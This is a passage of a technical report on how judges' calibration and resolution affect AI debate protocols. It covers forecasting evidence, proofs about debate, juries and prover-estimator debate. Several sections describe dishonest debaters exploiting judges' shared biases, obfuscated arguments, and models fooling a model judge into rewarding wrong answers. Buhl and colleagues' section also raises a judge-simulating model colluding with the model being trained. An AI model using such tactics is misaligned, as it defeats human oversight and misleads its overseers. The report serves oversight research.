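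The pattern is reversed for superforecasters, with a much larger difference in calibration. Mellers and colleagues still attribute the superforecasters' accuracy "in large part" to resolution. Both can be true, because a component can differ very consistently between two groups and still make up little of the score. The calibration figure probably also overstates the superforecasters' advantage. They made about 740 forecasts each, against about 100 for members of ordinary teams (author's own arithmetic), and chance inflates measured miscalibration when there are few forecasts. They were also the best performers of the previous year, so the comparison mixes their talent with the effect of working together.

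The number of forecasts makes the evidence on calibration look stronger than it is. The calibration curves for the first year use 83,318 forecasts, but these cover at most 85 questions, so there are nearly a thousand forecasts per outcome (author's own arithmetic). One surprise can therefore affect many forecasts at once. In December 2011 a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which settled a question about lethal clashes in the South or East China Sea. The best forecasters had started at about 20%, the usual frequency of such events, and then gone lower. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, on Brier's scale from 0 to 2, while untrained people working alone scored 1.31.

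Some of the miscalibration came from people who didn't update their forecasts. When they said 100%, they were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth.

### How much of the gain each component explains

A later comparison allows a rough estimate of how many points of Brier score each component contributes, which shares of variation don't show. In *Superforecasters*, Karvetski (2021) compared superforecasters with users of Good Judgment Open, a website where anyone can make forecasts, using 167,622 forecasts on 108 questions. Karvetski wrote the paper for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' services and so had an interest in the result.

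| Measure | Website users | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.259 | 0.166 |
| Average gap between forecast and frequency | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Mean forecast for events that happened | 0.676 | 0.741 |
| Mean forecast for events that did not | 0.164 | 0.116 |
| Slope (author's own arithmetic) | 0.512 | 0.625 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the superforecasters' higher AUC means that they separated events better and did not merely use better numbers. Their slope was also higher, even though overconfidence tends to raise the slope and the website users were more overconfident.

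If every gap for the website users had been 0.068, their REL would have been 0.068², or 0.0046, which is about 0.009 on the scale from 0 to 2. The same calculation gives almost zero for superforecasters. Miscalibration would then explain about a tenth of the 0.093 difference in Brier scores, and resolution would explain most of the rest. Unequal gaps would raise miscalibration's share, but the root-mean-square gap would have to be about 0.15, more than twice the average gap, for that share to reach half (author's own arithmetic). The estimate is rough because Karvetski calculated the Brier scores from forecasts made on the same question and day, but the other measures from all forecasts. Superforecasters updated more often, which may have made their AUC look better.

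Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divided the gains in the original tournament into bias, information and noise. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcomes. Satopää, quoted by the website Commoncog, says that training, teamwork and elite teams all reduced noise, and that as a rule of thumb about half of the improvement in accuracy came from this reduction. Training did not seem to give people more information, so it may have helped them make more consistent use of what they already knew.

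This is consistent with a gain in resolution, because noise worsens both of Murphy's components. Swapping judge B's two labels at random on one claim in six, as in the earlier die example, lowers RES by 0.05. If the labels stay at 0.8 and 0.2, REL also rises by 0.01 (author's arithmetic).

### Systems that differ in opposite directions

Superforecasters were better than other people at both calibration and resolution, but the four forecasting systems that Merkle and Hartman analyzed showed a different pattern. The systems' scores also use the scale from 0 to 2 and come from forecasts rounded to the nearest 10%.

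| System | RES | REL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.351 |

The systems with higher resolution were also worse calibrated. System 2 beat System 1 because it was better calibrated, but it beat System 4 only because it had better resolution, as its calibration was slightly worse. So how much of an improvement each component explains depends on which forecasters one compares.

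The pattern doesn't prove that better resolution harms calibration. Because the four Brier scores are close together, higher resolution almost has to come with higher calibration error. In a group with a wider range of skill, such as the Good Judgment volunteers, the same people can be better at both.

Some of these differences are also small. Merkle and Hartman estimate System 2's advantage over System 3 in resolution at between 0.003 and 0.050. Their interval reflects only random reordering of the answer options, so we can't infer from it whether System 2 would keep its lead on new questions. Rounding to the nearest 5% instead of 10% raised both components by about 0.02, but it changed the differences between Systems 2 and 3 by less than 0.01.

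### Why resolution depends on the questions

Because resolution can't exceed uncertainty, even a perfect forecaster has a RES of only 0.09 on Murphy's scale if one event in ten happens, compared with 0.25 if half of them do. Dividing RES by UNC corrects for this limit, but not for differences in difficulty between sets of questions. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.25 in the first week of a question and 0.07 in the last. The events were the same, but there was much more evidence about them by the last week.

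Pooling forecasts across topics can also show resolution that the forecaster lacks within each topic. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in a dry city and 50% of days in a wet one, and a forecaster always reports those two figures. The forecaster has no resolution within either city. But if we pool equal numbers of days from both, the base rate is 30% and RES is 0.04, about a fifth of the uncertainty. All of that resolution comes from knowing which city is wetter. A debate judge could get resolution in the same way by knowing that claims on one topic are usually true and claims on another are usually false.

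Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose their own questions, so the researchers compared each Brier score with other people's scores on the same question. The same comparison isn't possible for calibration and resolution, because they describe a whole set of forecasts and can't be calculated for a single question.

Merkle and Hartman's weighted decomposition deals with some of these difficulties. Tournament teams updated their forecasts daily, so a question open for a year would normally count far more than one that closed in a week. The method divides each question's weight equally among its days, so every question has the same total weight. It also adds empty options to questions with fewer answers, so that all questions have the same number of options before the random reordering described earlier.

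The method requires everyone to forecast the same questions at the same times, so it suits competing systems better than volunteers who choose what to answer. It also doesn't remove resolution that comes from knowing base rates. Suppose one in ten proposed events happens, and a forecaster gives every event a probability of 10%. If "it happens" is always the scored option, RES is zero. If the option is chosen at random, half the reports become 90% and RES rises to 0.16 out of 0.25 (author's own arithmetic). Merkle and Hartman mention a partial remedy, treating a change in the status quo as the event on every question. They did not use it in their example, and it doesn't fit questions about quantities such as share prices.

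### From forecasters to debate judges

The volunteers saw their Brier scores and eventually learned how their forecasts turned out. A debate judge may never get such feedback. A laboratory could train judges on questions with known answers, but being well calibrated on those wouldn't guarantee being well calibrated on harder ones.

Forecasters also answered dozens of questions a year, and nobody chose those questions to make them fail. In a recursive debate, a debater can steer the judge towards subclaims on which the judge's reports are unusually poor. The evidence on teamwork is also hard to apply to debate, because teammates shared information to make each other more accurate, while each debater chooses what to tell the judge in order to win.

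## What proofs about debate assume of the judge

Proofs about debate show that honesty is a debater's best strategy if the judge behaves in a certain way. Researchers have gradually made that assumed behavior more realistic, starting with a judge who never errs and moving to one who is wrong about an unknown share of questions. None of the four models described here lists calibration as an assumption, but a proof may still require it, depending on how the protocol uses the judge's probability estimate.

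### A judge who never errs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 model limits the judge's time but not its accuracy. The judge is a procedure that reads the question and the finished debate. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the question, for example as the square or the cube. Alice has a winning strategy if she can open with a statement and answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge's final check comes out in her favor.

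If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Buhl and colleagues note that cross-examination extends the result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to check. Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent to expose inconsistent answers.

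This model does not include calibration because the judge returns a single bit. If we treat the verdicts as probabilities of 0 and 1, REL is zero and RES equals UNC because every verdict is right.

A very small error rate can break the guarantee. In the earlier example of five subclaims at each of six steps, a debater who attacks a true claim can steer the debate to any of 15,625 small questions. If the judge is wrong about one in 10,000 such questions, scattered at random, there is a 79% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one question the attacker can reach (author's own arithmetic). A debater who defends a false claim can likewise try to build an argument whose only false subclaim is one the judge will accept.

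### An oracle that may answer at random

The 2018 result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate protocols. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the honest debater in these protocols needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more.

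This model treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. The oracle may be random, so it can return "true" on one call and "false" on the next for the same question. The debaters argue about how often it would return "true", and the judge can check a disputed figure by asking the oracle the same question many times.

That frequency is easily confused with a judge's report. If 70% of people would call a claim true, the oracle's frequency is 0.7, but this doesn't measure how often such claims are true. The proof guarantees that a debate ends as the full computation with the same oracle would have ended, so if people are wrong about something, the debate reproduces their mistake. A debater's figure has to match the oracle's frequency, but the model doesn't require the oracle to be calibrated against the truth.

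### Wrong about an unknown few

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allows the oracle to be wrong. He represents people as a map H from each question to a probability distribution over answers, because different people, or the same person on different days, may answer differently. An expensive procedure M, too long to run in full, asks H many questions and combines the answers. Theorists usually assume that M's output is safe. Irving considers this a strong assumption, since M would have to average out the noise in people's answers and avoid the questions on which people are systematically wrong.

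His weaker assumption is that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. He therefore also lets the attacking debater, Bob, choose a rule that marks questions making up at most a fraction ε of μ. Bob can rewrite the oracle's answer to any marked question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

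Bob's rule would be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and resetting its memory before asking it about each question. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many. But Cliff might need to do a great deal of thinking in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid that.

The choice of μ is a more serious difficulty. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them almost entirely to questions within that 1%. A laboratory can observe which questions its debaters produce, but it would then have to show that people are reliable on those questions, since a low error rate on ordinary questions wouldn't establish this.

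Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The discussion also includes a pessimistic analogy in which the oracle determines whether computer programs eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. Questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could rewrite every useful answer and still stay below ε. One proposed remedy is to compare ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. Another is to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little, which would set ε by what is useful rather than what is safe.

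Calibration is absent here too, but the assumption does require high resolution. Suppose we turn reports into verdicts by cutting them at one half. In a group of claims with the same report, of which a fraction f are true, the verdict is wrong on at least the smaller of f and 1 − f. That is never less than f(1 − f), whose average over the groups is UNC − RES. It follows that

RES ≥ UNC − error rate

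With half the claims true and an error rate of 1%, RES must be at least 0.24 out of a possible 0.25 (author's own derivation). Judge B from the earlier example is perfectly calibrated but has a RES of only 0.09, and 20 of B's 100 verdicts are wrong. High resolution is not sufficient either, because a judge can have the labels the wrong way round, as judge E does.

### "Good human input"

Buhl and colleagues' safety case uses a procedure, M, as a stand-in for the truth. Their M expands every argument and counterargument and asks a simulated human judge about each one at the end. They hypothesize that M's answers would be mostly true. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following only one path through the arguments.

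"Good human input" then requires bounds on both people's systematic error, measured against reality, and the simulation's systematic error, measured against people. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors because they expect random ones to average out over training. They also consider that the model simulating the judge might deliberately misrepresent people's judgments, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained.

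They propose testing people in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results might not carry over to other subjects. They also don't know how small the systematic error has to be. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues likewise list biased and context-sensitive judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and consider the properties of these judgments "strikingly under-examined".

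The safety case implies part of calibration. A judge whose reports are always ten points too high has a systematic error, and a strict enough bound on such error would exclude that judge. But a calibrated judge can still make systematic errors. Judge B gives 0.8 to 40 true claims and 10 false ones, so B is calibrated on these 50 claims. If B would give the ten false claims 0.8 every time, B is systematically wrong about each of them, and a debater who can recognize them can repeatedly exploit the error.

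### Verdicts, rewards and products

A protocol can use a judge's report in at least three ways, and each tolerates different errors.

If the protocol gets a verdict by checking whether the judge's reported probability is above one half, judges B, C and D are equivalent. They give the same verdict on every claim and each get 80 of 100 right, even though C is overconfident and D is underconfident. Miscalibration matters only when it moves a report across one half. C is off by 0.19, but this changes no verdicts. A judge who reports 0.49 for claims that are true 60% of the time is off by only 0.11, but gets 60% of the verdicts on those claims wrong, whereas a calibrated judge would get 40% wrong.

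Calibration matters more if the cutoff is elsewhere. Suppose a laboratory accepts a claim only when the judge gives it a probability of at least 0.95. It would accept 50 claims with C as the judge, ten of them false, and none with B or D.

When a reward is calculated from the judge's reported probability, the size of that probability matters too. The table shows how much more a debater earns on average by arguing the right side of a claim than the wrong side, under three reward rules (author's own arithmetic). In the first reward column, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. In the second, each debater gets the probability the judge gave their side. In the third, each gets the base-2 logarithm of that probability, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment.

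| Judge | Win or lose | Probability | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (verdict by coin toss) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.588 | 3.98 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| E | −0.60 | −0.36 | −1.20 |

The figures in the probability column equal the judges' slopes because half the claims are true. Suppose another part of training adds 0.2 for the wrong answer, perhaps because users find it more pleasant. Under the probability rule, honesty still gets the higher total reward when B or C is the judge, but not when D is. D separates true claims from false ones as well as B does, but D's reports are too underconfident to outweigh the added 0.2.

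C's advantage for honesty is large on average, but on the 20 claims that C misjudges, a debater earns 0.98 more for arguing the wrong side, compared with 0.6 under B and 0.2 under D. Debaters tend to find such cases during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that models trained against a model judge learn to fool it into rewarding wrong answers, and that a debate opponent reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

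Multiplying probabilities compounds miscalibration. Suppose an argument holds only if ten independent subclaims are all true, and the judge reports 0.95 for each when such subclaims are true 90% of the time. The product of the reports is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, while the true probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so a five-point error on each subclaim makes a probably false conclusion look probably true. With twenty subclaims, the judge's product is 0.36, about three times the true probability of 0.12 (author's own arithmetic).

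Random errors do less harm here. If the judge reports 0.85 or 0.95 at random for each subclaim, independently, the product still averages 0.35, with a typical deviation of about 0.06. But even exact calibration on the subclaims doesn't guarantee a correct product. The argument holds 90% of the time if the ten subclaims are always either all true or all false, but never holds if each is false in a different tenth of cases.

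Buhl and colleagues call a computation stable if small changes in the input probabilities don't change its outcome. A computation that multiplies ten reported probabilities and checks whether the product is above one half is unstable when the reports are near 0.93. Ten reports of 0.93 give 0.48 and ten of 0.94 give 0.54, so raising each report by 0.01 changes the outcome. Prover-estimator debate also relies on stability, although a debater supplies its probabilities.

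### What repetition can repair

A laboratory can ask for several verdicts on the same claim and follow the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often this fails. If n verdicts are independent and each is right with probability p, where p is above one half, the chance that the majority is not right is at most

exp[−2n(p − ½)²]

Setting this to 1% and solving for n gives the number of verdicts that is sure to be enough (author's own arithmetic).

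| Accuracy of each verdict | Verdicts sufficient for 99% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 15 |
| 80% | 26 |
| 70% | 58 |
| 60% | 231 |
| 55% | 922 |
| 51% | 23,026 |
| 50% | no number |

The bound asks for more verdicts than are needed. An exact calculation gives 13 at 80% accuracy and roughly 540 at 55%. By both the bound and the exact calculation, the number grows with the inverse square of the distance between the judge's accuracy and one half, so a judge who is only slightly better than chance must give a great many verdicts. At 55%, the bound requires about 920 verdicts to settle a single subclaim, about six times the 154 debates between people in Michael and colleagues' study. If judges are right less than half the time, adding verdicts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With judges who are right 45% of the time, the majority of 922 verdicts is wrong at least 99% of the time.

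Training also repeats judgments, so Buhl and colleagues can hope that random errors will average out. Because the model's behavior depends on the average reward over many debates, noise in single verdicts mostly slows learning. This works only if the average reward favors honesty on each kind of question the debaters can reach.

The calculation requires verdicts that are independent for a given claim, and a judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether they are. Two pools of judges could both be right 80% of the time. In one, every judge has an 80% chance of being right about any claim, and 26 verdicts are enough for the majority to be right 99% of the time. In the other, all the judges are right about the same 80% of claims and wrong about the rest, so the majority is right 80% of the time however many judges there are. To tell the pools apart, a laboratory would need several judgments on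 each claim.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes varies as much as the average of this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.3 (author's own arithmetic).

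Apple found a panel of about that quality among leading AI models. According to the blog post *9 Judges, 2 Votes*, Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes nine models from seven families whose errors overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent judges. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than if their errors had been independent, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel in every condition. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

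*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for models that grade answers. Three stronger language models judged 83 items on which a grading model called Jev was confidently wrong, and their median matched Jev's answer on 82 of them. "Wrong" here means different from the reference label, so some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Even so, none of the study's median juries clearly beat its best single judge.

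Shared errors can also arise inside an argument. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues get stability from a majority vote over pieces of evidence they assume are independent. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* argues that a debater could supply correlated evidence that passes every independence check a judge could run. The argument is plausible but untested. Its author doesn't work on debate and posted it partly to find someone who could check it.

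### Would a jury help?

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) apply this reasoning to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. "Judge hacking" means an AI system learns to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. According to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce this risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also stress that a jury must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average.

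The argument is strong if jurors make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven jurors is wrong about 1% of the 15,625 small questions in the earlier example. A debater facing a single juror would have about 156 errors to choose from. If the jurors' errors are independent, the chance that four or more are wrong about the same question anywhere in the tree is about 0.5%. But if a bias common to all seven affects one question in a thousand, the whole jury is still wrong about roughly 16 questions (author's own arithmetic). Voudouris, Witte and Akata accept this limit and predict that larger juries will not correct a bias their members share.

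Another objection is that a single bad juror can do a lot of damage. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that one corrupted judge can bias the usual kind of polled panel without limit, and proposes a more robust way to combine the scores. The danger is smaller when jurors report probabilities, since one juror in nine can move the average by at most 0.11 (author's own arithmetic). Robust methods protect against a few bad jurors, but they can't help when most of the jury makes the same mistake.

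The study that summarizes the jury argument also tested juries. When people voted in groups after reading a debate, 62.5% of the group decisions were right, compared with about 61% of individual judgments in the same data. Weighting votes by confidence raised the group figure to 65.3%. These percentages imply 72 groups, so the two voting rules differed by only two correct group decisions (author's own arithmetic). Under both rules, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher after the debate than before it, but most of that rise came from the debate rather than the voting.

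Calibration matters again when jurors' votes are weighted by their confidence. For independent jurors who are equally likely to err in either direction, the best weight is the logarithm of the odds that the juror is right. A juror who states 99% gets a weight of 4.6, and one who states 80% gets 1.4. If both are right 80% of the time, the overconfident juror can outvote three equally accurate colleagues who state 80% (author's own arithmetic). The study's human jurors did slightly better with weights, but two groups are too few to show that the more confident jurors deserved the extra influence.

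In the tests with AI models, the researchers prompted some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. Voting was right 53.8% of the time with three judges and 56.3% with seven, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the panels had a misled majority, so we would expect a result near 50% if most judges voted according to the belief they were given. The experiment therefore confirms that voting doesn't remove a shared bias, but it can't show how common such biases are among judges whom nobody has misled.

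Letting these judges talk to each other made little difference or made things worse. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority that had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. But in diverse panels of seven judges, drawn from different models and given different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The design doesn't show whether the models or the personas were responsible. The study also didn't test voting in diverse panels, the arrangement the case for juries most depends on.

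The debaters in these tests had no training in how to beat a particular jury. A jury that does well under those conditions might still fail against debaters who have spent thousands of rounds looking for claims on which its members agree and are wrong. For errors that everyone shares, Buhl and colleagues suggest changing the debate so that debaters can block claims on which people are likely to be biased. That would keep some of these claims from reaching the jury, but only if the debaters recognized the bias.

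## Probability estimates in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, one debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can therefore oppose a false argument without finding the step that is wrong, which a debater has to do in most other forms of debate. The estimator's probabilities are the main protection against a dishonest prover. The judge answers only one question, at the end, but a poor answer can make the whole protocol fail.

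### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* (2020). In debates between people, including debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step contains the error.

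A quick check proves that RSA-2048, a very large number used as a test in cryptography, has prime factors, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. A dishonest debater claims that there are no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. An honest debater who could always identify a false one, as the debate split each range into smaller ones, could factor the number.

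Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look different. In their physics examples, the two sides were harder to tell apart. To build such an argument, a debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In the honest arguments they wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about the smallest questions to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

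### The protocol round by round

The debate has d levels, and each claim has q subclaims. A rule gives the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The designers also choose a number ρ, which limits how fragile an argument may be, and set r = 1/ρ. In the version of 23 July 2026, the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability that it is. The protocol draws "true" or "false" with that probability. The prover earns rᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches its answer.
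2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination, and the rule turns it into an answer for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If the prover said "too low" at level k, it earns rᵏ × (answer − earlier probability). If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right", it earns nothing.
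5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Its probability is the one implied by the joint distribution.
6. At level 0, human judgment supplies the answer instead of the draw, and the prover's earnings have a weight of 1.

The estimator loses whatever reward the prover gains. Before the last level, the rewards depend only on how the estimator's new probabilities compare with its old ones, not on whether the claims are true.

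The prover chooses whether to say "too high" or "too low" after seeing the estimator's number, so the estimator's safest number is the one it believes, even though the reward is not a proper score. If the prover always had to say "too low", the estimator would do best to report 1 every time. Barnes and Christiano used a proper score to solve a similar problem. They pointed out that if the right probability is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98% of the time, so a reward for winning would encourage exaggeration.

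### Stability

An argument is ρ-stable if errors about its subclaims cause at most ρ times as much error about its conclusion. More exactly, if a joint distribution over answers to the subclaims gives each subclaim the wrong answer with probability at most ε, then the rule that combines those answers must give the conclusion the wrong answer with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and every such distribution.

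The definition limits each subclaim's own probability of error but lets the errors occur together in any pattern. An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities instead, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Two-thirds of the studies do, so the claim survives unless a sixth of all studies are wrong. The most efficient way to overturn it is to pick that sixth at random from the favorable two-thirds. Each favorable study is then wrong with probability 1/4, and the majority is always overturned. An error of 1/4 on each favorable study becomes an error of 1 on the claim, so ρ is 4.

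With 99 studies, ρ depends heavily on the size of the majority (author's own arithmetic).

| Favorable studies out of 99 | Reversals needed | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |

In the third row, an estimator could assume that 17 of the 66 favorable studies always fail together, and so give each study a 74% chance of being right while being certain that the majority is wrong. When a conclusion needs every subclaim, as in a mathematical proof, one error overturns it. A sound argument of that kind with five subclaims has a ρ of 5, according to the general result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*.

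### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness, one of the theorem's two parts, applies when a prover can correctly answer the main claim and all its subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument. If the prover answers honestly, its expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. The guarantee covers only the questions in the training distribution that meet these conditions.

Suppose there is one level of subclaims and ρ is 2, so an honest prover should earn at least 0.25. The main claim is true, the rule is a majority vote, and four of its five subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator gives the main claim a probability of only 0.4. The prover's expected initial payment is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10, and it says "too low". The estimator now has two options:

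- It can tell the truth about the subclaims. The draw then makes the main claim true, and the prover earns ½ × (1 − 0.4), or 0.30.
- It can keep its story consistent, so that the draw makes the main claim true only 40% of the time. Because the argument is stable, the estimator must then be wrong about some subclaim by at least 0.6/2, or 0.30. The prover picks that subclaim and earns at least 0.30 when the judge answers.

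The prover earns at least 0.40 either way, so the estimator loses at least 0.15 by lying (author's own arithmetic). The payoffs grow from level to level so that an estimator caught late still loses more than it gained earlier.

Soundness covers dishonest provers. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average earnings:

average earnings ≤ (share of questions answered correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

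Here η is a small number that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. A prover that always lies earns at most η. This bound doesn't require stability, so a fragile argument doesn't help a dishonest prover.

Together, the two parts imply that training should lead to honest answers on almost all questions if the prover chooses a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. But the incentive can be tiny. With six levels, an honest prover is guaranteed 1/128 when ρ is 2 but only 1/78,125 when ρ is 5 (author's own arithmetic).

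### One hidden flaw among ten subclaims

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with q subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimator gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. With ten subclaims, it gives each a 0.9 probability of being true.

These reports are perfectly calibrated, because nine of the ten subclaims are true, but they have no resolution, because all ten are the same. The prover can't gain on average by challenging them. If it picks a subclaim and says "too low", it earns 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero, and saying "too high" also averages to zero (this report's arithmetic). Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that if the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the estimator's error falls to at most 1/q², or 0.01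 here.

The estimator needs to know that the main claim is false, as both debaters do in the RSA example. It must also say that exactly one subclaim fails. If it treated the ten subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten are true would be 35%, and the prover could earn money by pointing out that this contradicts a probability of zero for the main claim.

The prover would also profit if it knew where the flaw was. It could pick the false subclaim, say "too high" and earn 0.9. So the estimator must have any information the prover has, but it doesn't need resolution beyond that. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy as often as it needs to. This assumption is reasonable if the two debaters are copies of one model, but less so if the prover is much stronger.

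### Sound arguments that the protocol rejects

Now suppose all ten subclaims are true, so the main claim is too. An estimator with no resolution can't tell this argument from the flawed one, so it again gives zero for the main claim and 0.9 for each subclaim. With one level and ρ set to 2, the honest prover earns nothing from the first two payments and 0.1 from the last, which is less than the 0.25 guaranteed for a stable argument (author's own arithmetic). The guarantee doesn't apply, because ten subclaims that must all be true have a ρ of 10.

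A laboratory could set ρ to 10 so that the guarantee covers this argument. But with six levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be one ten-millionth, which is too little to train on.

A better-informed estimator could detect that the ten steps are sound, but it would get a higher reward by giving the same probabilities as an estimator that couldn't. The protocol therefore has to treat a sound but fragile argument like an obfuscated one. This is safe, because a dishonest prover gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, but it makes the protocol less useful, because it can't reward a prover for being right unless the prover finds a less fragile argument for the same conclusion.

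Some subjects may allow a sturdier argument. A programmer who can't prove that a large change is correct can add tests until no single test matters much. Mathematical proofs are harder to reinforce, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs in a form a computer can check.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that fragility is a problem even without an estimator. In its protocol, one debater states which subclaims are true, and the opponent either shows that the argument is too fragile or picks a subclaim at random, using weights calculated from the rule. Against a false claim, each pick finds a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, and the opponent never has to estimate whether anything is true. This guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average. But the paper proves that if every way of breaking down a claim is at least this fragile,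 any protocol that can only query human judgment needs on the order of ρᵈ queries, even with better probability estimates.

### Why calibration on average is too weak

An estimator can be calibrated over all subclaims and still lose to a prover that chooses which subclaim to debate. In an example made up for this report, an estimator reports 0.7 for each of 100 technical subclaims and 100 plain ones. If 50 of the technical subclaims and 90 of the plain ones are true, then 140 of the 200, or 70%, are true. The estimator is calibrated overall because its overestimates for technical subclaims cancel its underestimates for plain ones.

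| Subclaims | Report | Share true | Prover's best call | Average gain at the last level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.7 | 50% | too high | 0.2 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 90% | too low | 0.2 |
| Picked at random, type ignored | 0.7 | 70% | none | 0 |

The prover only needs to know which subclaims are technical, not whether any particular one is true. It would gain 0.2 by lying, about 26 times the reward for honesty in a debate with six levels and a ρ of 2.

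Letting the prover choose among subclaims also magnifies rare errors. Suppose an estimator is exactly right about nine subclaims in ten and off by 0.5 on the tenth, for an average error of 0.05. If a prover can recognize the bad estimates and picks one subclaim from each set of five, it will find a bad estimate in 41% of sets, so the average error on its picks is about 0.2 (author's own arithmetic).

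*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimization pressure concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Fairness researchers had already identified this weakness of average calibration. A lender who assigns everyone in a poor district the district's average probability of repaying a loan is calibrated for that district but harms its most reliable borrowers. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of possibly overlapping groups if it is calibrated within each group, up to a small error.

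In the example, an estimator that reported 0.5 for technical subclaims and 0.9 for plain ones would be multicalibrated for those two groups. Its resolution would rise from 0 to 0.04 because the groups differ in how often their subclaims are true (author's own arithmetic). Multicalibration therefore requires enough resolution to reflect every such difference between the groups in the collection.

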